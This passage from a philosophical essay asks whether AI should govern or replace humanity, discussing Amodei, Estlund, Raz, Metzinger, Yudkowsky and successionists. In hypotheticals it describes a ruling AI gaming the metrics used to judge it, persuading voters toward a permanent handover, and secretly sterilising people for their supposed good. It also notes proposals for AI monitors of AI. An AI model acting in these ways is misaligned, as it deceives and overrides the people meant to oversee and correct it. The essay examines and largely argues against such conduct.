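Amodei replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He denied that people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called handing governance over to it a terrible idea. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it is true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He applies the same argument to government by AI. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car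 or designing a cancer drug, and has mixed views about automating those. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei did not address some of his earlier remarks. In February he told the New York Times that he wanted AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would give orders to people and other AI systems. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks like surgery. The 2024 remark is a prediction, so it doesn't show that he wanted this, but it describes something close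 to what he now says people should avoid.

His distinction between tasks and government works well against an open handover, in which somebody proposes to put an AI in charge. It helps less against drift, because every activity in Ball's imaginary company is a task, and so is most of what a finance ministry does. If AI writes the forecasts, drafts the budget, negotiates with the departments and makes the payments, an elected minister may still sign the result, but she is governing only if she can change it and understand the consequences.

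### Is there a stable alternative?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, denied that Ball's silent consensus existed and rejected handover. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued that people should keep control with the help of AI systems that monitor other AI systems. For this to work, trustworthy systems would have to stay more capable than untrustworthy ones, which would have to stay too weak to endanger the world. Barak doesn't think the industry is on course for this. His plan seems to need a limit on the speed of AI progress, and he has no good method for setting or enforcing one.

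Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has made a more modest proposal that governments require companies to report how much of AI development they have already automated. Such reports would help people see what is happening, but wouldn't by themselves allow anyone to correct or stop it.

A more pessimistic view is that no developer has a stable alternative to handover. On this view, most developers know that people don't want handover, but they plan only to improve alignment and monitoring step by step and hope that someone finds a better answer, perhaps the AIs themselves. Other proposals are either worse or would soon fail under competition. The only plan that avoids handover without being at least as dangerous would then be not to build superintelligence.

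Wang's and Barak's doubts give this view some support. But it is hard to prove that no alternative exists, and the lack of a convincing plan in late 2026 is only moderate evidence that nobody will find one. Handover isn't stable by default either. Alexander's AI president has to be well aligned from the beginning, because if voters can't remove it, they can't correct a mistake in its values. If developers could make an AI that reliable, they might also be able to make one that reliably lets people overrule it. The main reasons to hand over control anyway would then be competition between firms or states and Alexander's fear of the people who would otherwise give the orders.

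### Facts, values and words

Part of the disagreement is about words. Axios reportedly described people ceding *some* decisions, and Amodei denied wanting them to surrender their *free will*, so both could be right. People would lose agency, not free will. The finance minister whose ledger no longer controls any payments can still choose freely, but her choices have no effect. "Handover" is ambiguous too, because Wang uses it to mean a transfer of society as a whole, while Alexander also uses it for an army of machines that leaves elections in place.

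Altman, Wang, Ball and Amodei seem to disagree very little about values, since all publicly reject handing society over to AI. The clearest conflict of values is between Amodei and Alexander. Amodei rejects rule without self-government even if it might be more efficient. Alexander suggests that if an AI would be a better president by every measure, readers should vote for it. Better evidence about how well AI governs wouldn't settle their disagreement, although both might prefer an AI that voters could remove at the next election to a permanent one.

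The remaining disputes are mostly factual. A confidential survey could establish how many people at Anthropic and its rivals expect a handover and how many want one. Ball told Axios that the idea was very common in AI safety circles but that only some who held it thought it was good, whereas Leike denied there was a consensus. Amodei's claim that the companies' products barely differ could be checked by comparing what each company lets its systems do without human approval. It will be much harder to find out whether people can keep control of systems far more capable than themselves, because a conclusive test would require building such systems, and if people couldn't keep control, they might not be able to switch the systems off. Altman's warning about control of the future, in the headline of TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, applies to that test as much as to a deliberate handover.

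## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Suppose auditors review twenty years of budgets and find that, judged by the finance minister's own goals, the ministry's system would have done better than she did in nineteen of them. Many people would conclude that the system should set the next budget. That conclusion is about *legitimacy*, the right to rule, but the auditors measured only skill. Amodei rejects the inference from skill to legitimacy for both AI and autocrats, but to show that it fails we have to identify the mistaken step.

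The reasoning is at least as old as Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. Political theorists call rule by those who know best *epistocracy*. Applied to a machine, the argument runs:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. The machine knows better than people do which decisions these are.
3. Whoever knows better should have authority over those who know less.
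4. So the machine should have authority over people.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out a similar argument for rule by a human elite. Many democrats reject its first premise, because they think political questions are matters of taste, or its second, because they think political knowledge is spread evenly.

The first premise is hard to deny. Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that without it we could hardly make sense of criticising politicians or choosing between candidates. A budget that leaves hospitals without anaesthetics is worse than one that doesn't. The second premise may come true for forecasts and for choosing the means to agreed goals. It is much more doubtful for choices between goals, such as whether to fund reading lessons or operations, so even a very capable machine might satisfy it for only part of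 a budget.

### Estlund's objection

The philosopher David Estlund disputes the third premise, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006). A writer at Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of a sister-in-law who is a dietitian. She is the better judge of what the writer should eat, but this gives her no right to run the writer's kitchen.

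Expertise needs some further justification to give a person authority, and Estlund thinks this justification must be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, because a state forces people to comply. He was arguing with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more power. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists make better decisions, and Estlund thinks this is enough to defeat the proposal, even if the doubters are wrong.

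Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund had already accepted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too and that his question sometimes has a good answer.

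Caplan is right that being in the majority does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. If 51% of a country votes to take the savings of the other 49%, the size of the majority is a poor justification. But an election also gives each person an equal say, which rule by a panel of economists or a machine does not.

Estlund's logical point holds however good the machine becomes, because being right does not by itself give it the right to rule. His reason for thinking that no expert has that right is less secure, because it depends on reasonable people continuing to doubt the expert. If a system forecast every recession for fifty years, perhaps only unreasonable people would still doubt its forecasts, and Estlund's test might then let it make at least some economic decisions.

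### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a principle that could connect better judgement to a right to rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, is that someone normally has authority over you if obeying them would help you comply with the reasons you already have better than deciding for yourself would.

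Suppose a driver in fog sees a temporary speed limit of 30. The traffic controller can see a pile-up two miles ahead that she can't. She already has reason not to crash, and she is more likely to avoid crashing if she obeys the sign than if she relies on her own view of the road. The controller's authority is a service to her, and it extends only as far as obeying helps her do what she already has reason to do.

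Raz adds an *independence condition*. As *The Service Conception* explains, the matter must be one where complying with reason is better than deciding for oneself. Choosing a husband fails this condition because part of the value of a woman's marriage lies in her having chosen it. She would have no duty to marry the man a machine picked, even if it predicted happy marriages better than anyone.

On this view, a machine that is right more often than the people it governs could have real authority over drug doses or air traffic. It would have to earn that authority separately for each topic and each person. Raz accepted, for instance, that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's rules on drug safety. Few human experts would know enough to be exempt from a superintelligence's authority in this way, so the independence condition would have to be the main limit on its power.

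Raz's condition may not be able to do this in politics. One voter among fifty million doesn't decide the budget for herself the way she decides whom to marry. She mostly obeys other people's choices. If a machine takes over the budget, she loses an equal share in a joint decision, and the condition is little help in judging what that share is worth.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall has a more basic objection, summarised in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). He argues that people don't come under someone's authority just because they would do better by obeying. A client who ignores an excellent pension adviser may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience. A ruler claims to have that standing. If Darwall is right, Raz has shown only when people would be wise to follow a machine, which is enough for a machine that gives advice but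 doesn't establish a right to rule.

### Recognising the better judge

Even if Raz is right, people benefit from obeying an expert only if they can tell who the expert is. Viehoff builds his case against epistocracy on this condition. The expert's authority is supposed to make up for the subject's poor judgement, so it does not help if the subject needs equally good judgement to find the expert.

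Suppose the minister decides correctly 70% of the time. A good system would be right 95% of the time and a bad one 40%, and she has to choose between them. If she picks the good one with probability i and then obeys it, she will be right with probability

0.95i + 0.4(1 − i) = 0.4 + 0.55i

This is more than 0.7 only if i is above about 0.55. If the bad system were always wrong, i would have to be above 0.74, so she would need to be better at choosing systems than at making decisions. Viehoff thinks people normally have to meet this stricter standard. In the example, whether she has to meet it depends on how often the bad system is wrong. For superintelligence, the stricter standard is probably safer, since a system that hid its real goals could do far more harm than one that was just often wrong.

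People can often recognise a skill they lack. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether they fit, and a minister who can't forecast revenue can compare a forecast with the accounts. But Viehoff argues that there is no such separate test for moral judgement. To assess a machine's record on fairness, the minister has to use her own view of fairness. Citizens with different views will therefore pick different machines, and none of those machines will have political authority, because such authority has to cover nearly everyone in a territory.

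He allows one exception, for someone who notices that, after reflection, she keeps coming round to the judgement another person reached at once. The minister could test a system this way by recording her verdict on each case immediately and again a month later, keeping the system's verdict sealed until she has recorded both. The test would be worthless if the system talked to her during that month. If her second verdicts kept matching the system's, she would have a reason to defer to it when she had no time to reflect.

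A machine in power could also influence the record by which people judge it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with a limited constitutional role and assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He thinks Raz's theory gives it the most promising route to legitimacy. But citizens would have to compare its results with what would have happened without it. Meanwhile, the machine would be changing the world and could anticipate how they would measure its results. If a health ministry judges hospitals by waiting times, the machine could shorten them by getting doctors to refer fewer patients. The ministry could choose a better measure, but the machine might be the only one able to tell whether it still tracked health.

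This is a serious problem for fine comparisons, but less so for gross failures. People can tell without a statistical model whether they have enough to eat and whether the police let them leave town. That knowledge could expose a disastrous ruler, but it couldn't show that a tolerable one was making people slightly worse off every year.

### The threat of algocracy

Public decisions could become less legitimate long before anyone proposed a machine as ruler. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that people must be able to participate in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

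Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so a book may end up next to a saucepan. Everyone can understand that this saves space, but no worker can find anything without a route from the software. Danaher fears that tax offices and courts will also come to rely on software whose workings people can't follow. He thinks a taxpayer must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led the system to flag her, not just know that it flags likely cheats.

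Secrecy is easier to fix than reasoning that people cannot understand. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the workings secret. The court required that judges be warned about the program's limits, and it allowed the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. A law could force the company to publish its formula, but no law could make people understand reasoning beyond human ability. Rost expects such reasoning to be normal for superintelligence, since a machine restricted to reasoning that people can follow would lose its advantage.

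He overstates this, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A parliament that could never design the best railway timetable can still check that no two trains are due on the same track at once. A machine could keep much of its advantage in problems like these, but it would lose more of it where the case for a decision depends on thousands of uncertain forecasts.

A decision can also be legitimate when no reasons are given for it. English juries give none for their verdicts, yet most people accept their authority. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* answers Danaher along these lines, arguing that opacity takes away legitimacy only by causing violations of people's rights and of obligations to them. Suppose a taxpayer can't find out why an automated system chose her for an audit. The opacity does her little harm if she can see the evidence, correct it before an independent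 tribunal and recover her costs, but a great deal if the tribunal has to trust the same system about whether the evidence is sound.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only a few specialists can, the public would be ruled by those specialists instead of by algorithms. Giving every citizen an AI helper might make matters worse. He notes that strong chess players tended to do badly in human-computer teams because they overruled the computer too often, which suggests that people in such teams do better when they defer to the computer.

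Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of the algorithms. They can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' hidden biases. Programmers can build their own biases into the software, as Danaher says, but fairness and accuracy should still be weighed against legitimacy. His argument shows that better results can come with a loss of legitimacy, but not that the loss always outweighs the benefits.

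### An AI on the ballot

An election might seem to answer Estlund's question, because the winner can say the voters made it boss. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a 2028 presidential election between JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. The AI can't lie and has no self-interest. It consults wiser people where it is weak, has thought carefully about when to defer to the public, and agrees with the reader more than any rival does. Alexander argues that white people who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who resembled them, and he sees no reason to care more that a candidate is made of silicon.

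Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey an expert *because* she is an expert from the claim that an expert should fill an office whose authority has some other basis. He rejects the first claim for politics, but allows voters to consider competence when they fill an office. Citizens benefit from an abler president even if most of them can't tell that she is abler.

Estlund's objection is compatible with voting for an AI and applies only if the AI rules without winning the vote. If Claude 10 wins with 55% of the vote, the other 45% should accept the result because they had an equal vote, even if they don't agree that Claude is wiser. If Claude loses by a single vote, the worse candidate becomes president. Claude would be a usurper if it took office anyway, although everything Alexander says about its qualities would still be true.

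Voters could give Claude a president's powers for four years, but not powers that no president has, such as cancelling the next election. They also couldn't consent on behalf of foreigners whom its decisions affect. Electing Claude wouldn't make it aligned, either. Alexander stipulates that it is, but real voters would have to estimate this from tests and promises.

Their uncertainty matters much more if they can't take the office back. Suppose a good AI president is worth 1 unit a year to the country compared with a human one, and a bad one costs 10 units a year. Over fifty years, a good one brings 50. A bad one costs 40 if voters remove it after its first term, and 500 if they can't. If p is the probability that the AI is good, voters should choose a removable AI when

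50p > 40(1 − p)

which means when p is above 44%. For a permanent one, the 40 becomes 500 and p has to be above 91%. Someone who is 80% sure of Claude 10 should therefore vote for it as president and against it as president for life.

The gap between those thresholds depends on voters recognising a bad president within four years and on that president leaving. Rost draws a comparison with Rome's dictators, who had full powers for at most six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. He lived among people who could make him regret staying, and Rost doubts that anyone could put a superintelligence under similar pressure. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that nobody may feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone regards as superintelligent. Voters might then re-elect Claude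 10 for decades because they had stopped trusting their own doubts. The paper supports using AI to help people discover what they collectively think, as long as the AI's findings don't bind them.

A permanent AI president would also do badly by the standard of *non-domination*, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. By this standard, people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Rost also argues that any superintelligent ruler would dominate people, because its greater ability would itself give it such power. This seems too quick, because great ability makes a ruler harder to check but not impossible to check. Most armies could overthrow their governments, but their power is divided among many soldiers who have to live under the result. Rost himself accepts that several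 machines restraining one another could change his analysis.

### Consent to a permanent ruler

A country could still vote for an AI ruler that never has to leave office. The AI's supporters could argue that consent is the best claim to rule, and that free people may give away what belongs to them.

Patients consent to operations they don't understand, and their consent counts partly because surgeons can tell them how earlier patients fared. The first country to hand itself over to machines permanently would have no earlier cases to learn from. Its voters could still understand the main risk, which is that nobody knows how the arrangement will turn out and nobody can undo it. That may be enough for an adult to decide to risk her own future.

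In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a contract to become a slave should be void because it uses a person's freedom to abolish that freedom. People can still bind themselves for a limited time. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while they sailed past the Sirens. They were right to hold him to that decision, and they untied him afterwards. A machine could legitimately hold a country to a promise in the same way, for example by refusing to release a pension fund during an election campaign, but after a permanent handover of power the country would never regain control.

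Consent gives later generations even less reason to obey. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that laws should expire after nineteen years, when most of the adults alive at their enactment would be dead. Madison answered that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who benefit from them can fairly inherit some of the debts. He was right that we can't avoid binding our descendants. No living American voted for the Constitution, but Americans can amend it, so their continued acceptance of it is some evidence of consent.

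If nobody could remove a machine from power, people's acceptance of its rule would be little evidence that they consented to it. The philosopher David Hume argued similarly in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by failing to jump into the sea. Later generations might also forget why anyone had trusted the machine. Viehoff warns that people who obey for reasons unconnected with expertise, such as habit, won't notice when the expertise is gone.

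The machine could also shape the consent it receives. Suppose 45% of voters favour a permanent handover until a system writes to each of them personally, using only true statements, and 60% then vote yes. Ordinary campaigns change minds too, so the shift alone doesn't invalidate the vote. But if the system could have produced a 60% vote *against* handover with equally true letters, the result reflects the system's choice and would have been the same had voters started out with different opinions. A brilliant human campaigner might have the same power, but she normally faces opponents of similar skill. Voters could reduce the problem by keeping the candidate system out of the campaign, provided that no other system campaigns for the same result.

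### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

Self-government is hardest to justify when a machine understands what is good for people better than they do and sincerely wants it for them. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines such a superintelligence. It fully respects human interests and the values its makers gave it, and people acknowledge it as an authority on ethics as well as facts.

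The machine studies all the evidence about conscious life and finds that people and animals suffer far more than they realise. It also finds that people treat suffering as more urgent than joy, and infers that they value preventing suffering more than creating happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. People can't accept this, because evolution has given them an *existence bias* that makes them do almost anything to prolong their lives. The machine then decides to act benevolently.

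The superintelligence in Metzinger's scenario arrives at *anti-natalism*, the view that coming into existence is bad, but he doesn't describe what it does next. He stresses that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and don't want to kill anyone. He presents the scenario as a tool for thinking and gives it no probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* also emphasises that he isn't making a prediction.

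Part of the machine's argument could be sound. People may misremember how much pain they have felt, and a machine with better records could correct them. If it showed a couple that any child of theirs would live in constant agony, they might decide against having one and so avoid an error by their own standards. Metzinger concedes that his general claim about suffering might be false, and that the machine might change people's brains so that their lives contained more good than bad, but he thinks wild animals would still suffer.

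But the machine can't learn how to weigh pains against pleasures from a record of them alone. Suppose a woman's day has 14 pleasant hours and 2 unpleasant ones, all equally intense. Her day is good on balance only if an unpleasant hour counts for less than seven pleasant ones. The machine could try to infer the weight from her choices. Her clearest choice is to go on living, which suggests a weight below seven, but the machine discards it as biased. Evolution produced both that choice and her wish to avoid pain, so the machine needs a reason to discard the first while trusting the second.

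Metzinger makes this harder for himself by denying that there are moral facts. If moral facts existed, the machine might have discovered that suffering matters more than survival. Without them, it has only human desires and intuitions to work from, which it says it is trying to make consistent. Someone who wants to live and hates pain can become consistent either by giving up the wish to live or by deciding that life is worth the pain. If she studies the machine's data, believes all of it, and still wants to live, she has made no mistake by the test that separates errors of fact from differences about ends. The machine can answer that her bias made her say so, but it would give that answer to any objection, so her objections could never count as evidence against it.

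Estlund's question also applies to a machine that is right. Metzinger imagines the machine gently explaining its findings, which a human anti-natalist may also do. But if it secretly made people infertile, being right would not give it the authority to do so. Metzinger predicts that humanity would declare war on such a machine. War would be justified if the machine acted on its conclusion, but would be an overreaction if it only argued for it.

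### Following what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a different way to look past people's stated wishes. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these idealised wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

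In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves what he wants better than doing what he asks. This corrects an ordinary factual mistake, and few people would object.

Metzinger's machine decides for itself which human desires are biases, whereas Yudkowsky's would, at least in principle, rely on people's own ideals. Someone who wishes she were less jealous would want it to discount her jealousy, but very few people wish they were less attached to being alive. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to require much stronger evidence for doing something people couldn't understand than for stopping them from doing something they would regret. These safeguards make it unlikely that his machine would end the human race on the grounds that people would approve if they were wiser.

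Knowing more can change what people want, so an unlikely result is still possible. The result may also depend on the order in which people learn. Someone who studies animal suffering before she has children might come to different values from someone who studies it afterwards, and both would count as better informed. The designers have to choose an order or a way of averaging over several. They face that choice even if people's idealised values agree, since the same method of idealising could push everyone in the same direction.

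The larger difficulty is that nobody can question the idealised people. If the machine reports that a wiser humanity would close the hospitals, actual humanity can't check unless it becomes wiser first. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that someone who claims to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore or bully actual people. He had in mind human rulers, who had often guessed badly what those selves wanted. A superintelligence might guess very well, but even a correct guess that people would agree to something doesn't mean they have agreed.

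Doctors already use a patient's idealised wishes when she can't express her actual ones. If she is unconscious, they may try to work out what she would have chosen, and a machine with enough information about her could help them. If she wakes up, understands her situation and refuses the treatment, they stop it, even if their model of her was excellent.

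## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children. They live out long, comfortable lives and leave the Earth to machines that are happier, wiser and kinder than people were. No machine has overruled anybody, so the objections about legitimacy don't apply, but people could still disagree about whether the end of humanity was a loss.

Successionists think it needn't be. Unlike handoverists, they don't require the change to serve human interests. Their reasoning usually goes like this:

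1. A world is good because it contains some valuable feature, such as consciousness or flourishing.
2. Machines could have more of this feature than people.
3. Being human has no further value of its own.
4. So machines may replace people, and perhaps they should.

Successionists want a fuller planet, unlike the machine Metzinger imagined, which preferred an empty one. Their three premises, if true, show only that a world of machines would be better. Concluding that anyone is permitted to bring it about requires a further argument.

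### Who defends replacement

Moravec argued mostly from kinship between humans and machines. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he said he was "not as alarmed as many" about machines overtaking us because he saw them as "ourselves in more potent form".

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, puts more weight on inevitability. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he accepted in a 2023 talk that AIs might "displace us from existence" but argued that we should not resist. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect succession by AI or by AI-augmented people: humanity has no single authority that could decide how the world should run, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent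 beings will gain resources and power over time.

These reasons to expect succession don't show that it would be good. Everyone dies eventually, but that is no reason not to treat pneumonia. The lack of a single authority also matters less than Sutton suggests. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer without a world government to force them, although that was an easier case because manufacturers could sell substitutes.

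The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a thing's descendants are the later things that it causes and that resemble it, and DNA is only one way to pass on that resemblance. He says human evolution has long depended mostly on culture, and AIs inherit as much of our culture as they can absorb. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

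Hanson admits that, by this definition, a pebble that knocks other pebbles along also has descendants. He considers them nearly worthless because they share few features with whoever kicked the first pebble and soon stop moving. But then the shared features are what matter, and calling something a descendant adds very little. One of his readers objected that he hadn't explained why anyone should *care* about AI descendants. Biology and tradition have taught people to care about their children, and calling AIs descendants doesn't extend that feeling to them.

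Hanson also says the descendants most worth indulging are those that do the least harm to other descendants. Human children are descendants too, so an AI that took their place would do badly by his standard. His argument better supports welcoming AIs alongside people than replacing people with them.

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, offers a more careful argument. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds with everything that matters in ours, including love and joy, but without ageing, cruelty or desires that nothing could satisfy, and then considers what we owe to future generations.

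Most people agree that it would be wrong to ruin the climate of 2200 to make ourselves slightly richer. But a policy that large affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people of 2200 would not exist if we had chosen differently. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Shiller argues that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to a worse-off population than we could have had. The same reasoning should then favour a policy that leads to a better-off population. He concludes that if we can greatly improve future lives with a comparatively small sacrifice, we should, even if those lives are lived by machines.

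Suppose an island can support either 1,000 people with a well-being of 6 each or 5,000 machines with a well-being of 9 each. Total well-being is 6,000 with people and 45,000 with machines. Shiller doesn't commit to adding up well-being this way, but he thinks machines could make the same resources go much further.

He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it. He rejects force and suicide, and says that nobody should be barred from having children. Humanity would instead die out over several generations, each smaller than the last, and the final people would have their artificial progeny for company.

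People could try to improve themselves instead of being replaced. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than fixing bodies that evolution didn't make easy to repair, and that improved humans would still need a lot of food and space. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that a small number of them would be enough for that. On the island, keeping 100 people would take up the room of 500 machines and lower the total from 45,000 to 41,100. Eliminating those last 100 people would therefore raise the total by less than a tenth, which is a much weaker argument than the original figures gave for replacing most of the population.

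Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and asked whether machines might carry it further than we can. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though this doesn't mean they agreed with him. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the other attendees that he wanted AI to be a tool.

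Faggella calls what matters "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes this to mean "the spark of life". Shapiro used to believe in succession and still finds the arguments for it compelling, though he now rejects them. Potentia is so vague that nobody can tell whether machines would have more of it than people, which makes premise 2 impossible to assess. A measurable value wouldn't necessarily help. On one standard mathematical measure of complexity, for example, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare.

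### Whether anyone would be there

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a future full of technological wonders but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, which he called a Disneyland without children. If machines have no experiences, premise 2 is false on any view that locates value in experience.

Scott Alexander describes two futures in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In the good one, machines have hopes and political squabbles, build monuments to great robots of the past, and make art that humans might barely understand. In the bad one, an unconscious system turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would accept AIs as successors more readily if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. A paperclip-maker would study physics because that helps it make paperclips, but it would have no such reason to write music.

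His other two conditions matter less than consciousness. A single vast mind might be a strange successor to humanity, but if it were conscious, it could still enjoy music. If machines had no experiences, a million separate ones would be no better than one.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that even conscious machines would have no rightful claim to take our place. In his view, ethics depends on feeling what our actions do to others, which requires a central nervous system, and that can only grow biologically. Fear, for example, involves a racing heart and wide pupils as well as a thought. He compares a machine that imitates empathy to a psychopath.

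Stewart is right that imitation doesn't prove feeling, but he asserts without showing that nobody could build something that does what a nervous system does. People paralysed from the neck down lose much of the bodily feedback he describes, yet they still know that murder is wrong. Shiller, by contrast, argues that if artificial parts can do everything neurons do, a machine built from them would act as we do, and it would be hard to deny that it also has experiences. He concedes that we might never know whether it does, and calls scepticism about this very reasonable.

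Asking machines whether they are conscious won't settle the question. Kulveit points out that chatbot personas spread more easily among unsupervised users if they claim to be conscious, while companies often instruct their models to deny it. Both pressures would affect a machine's answer whether or not it has any experiences.

Given this uncertainty, simply comparing expected totals leads to an uncomfortable result. On the island, replacement would have the higher expected total if the probability that the machines are conscious were above 6,000/45,000, or about 13%. Someone who chose replacement at a probability of 20% would be accepting an 80% chance of leaving no conscious beings on the island.

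Even on successionist assumptions, it would usually be better to delay replacing people. If machines could flourish for a million years, taking another thousand years to find out whether they are conscious would lose at most a thousandth of that future, while replacing people too early could lose all of it. Waiting is less useful if nobody can find out, but then nobody will ever have good evidence for premise 2 either.

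### Preferring one's own kind

A woman comes home to find that somebody has replaced her husband and children with a kinder husband and cleverer children. Her original family is safe and happy in another country. By most measures the new household is better, but she has lost her family, and it would be odd to tell her she has overlooked the benefits.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery similarly says she would rather have our actual descendants spread to other planets than an AI successor, even if they did so more slowly and with less well-being. She would support building a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but not simply because it would be better.

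The comparison with a family isn't exact, since nobody has a personal relationship with the people of the year 12,000. But a family line can end only if some generation has no children, and many people in that generation would want children, so they could object even if they felt no love for distant strangers.

In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species. He argued that we can have this loyalty without thinking that humans matter to the universe. We judge from a human point of view, he held, and there is no cosmic point of view from which we could learn that we matter less. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without us. If a human accepted their reasoning and offered to help them, Williams thought the appropriate question would be "Which side are you on?"

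Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his work on the treatment of animals, answered that people also ask this question in racial and religious conflicts, usually to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. The Google co-founder Larry Page is said to have called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Shiller likewise compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

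This is a good objection to mistreating conscious machines. A father may save his own child from a fire before a neighbour's, but he may not take food from the neighbour's child. It is a much weaker objection to not building the machines, because racism harms people who exist, whereas a species that never exists has no members to wrong. Alexander also thinks it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

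A successionist can accept all this and still say that the world would be better with machines in our place, just as a stranger might accept that a mother may favour her own child without agreeing that the child is more valuable. Partiality is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that we should replace ourselves than to the claim that doing so would improve the world. Williams would reply that no one can make the second claim from outside every point of view. But Shiller makes it from a human point of view, appealing to things people already value, such as love and an end to suffering.

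### Why it might matter that humanity continues

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler tries to show how much we depend on people who will live after us. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. In another case, taken from a P. D. James novel, everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no new people are born. He expects that many activities would then seem pointless. A researcher might stop looking for a cancer treatment that would take sixty years to develop, even though she never expected to benefit from it herself.

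If Scheffler is right, Shiller's principle may not apply. It requires us to improve the future only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and the last generations would lose a great deal if most of their work lost its meaning. Shiller expects them to be content because machines would keep them company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further and uses Scheffler's idea, which he calls the "collective afterlife", to argue that creating artificial offspring could make our lives *more* meaningful.

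Whether machines could play this role probably depends on the kind of work, and they are likely to need less of our work the more they improve on us. Cancer research would lose its point, because machines don't get cancer. A mathematician could hope that machines would build on her theorem, but they might find it trivial. A novelist who writes about jealousy needs readers who know what jealousy is like. Shiller's machines could be designed to feel it, but he hopes to leave out many of our psychological weaknesses.

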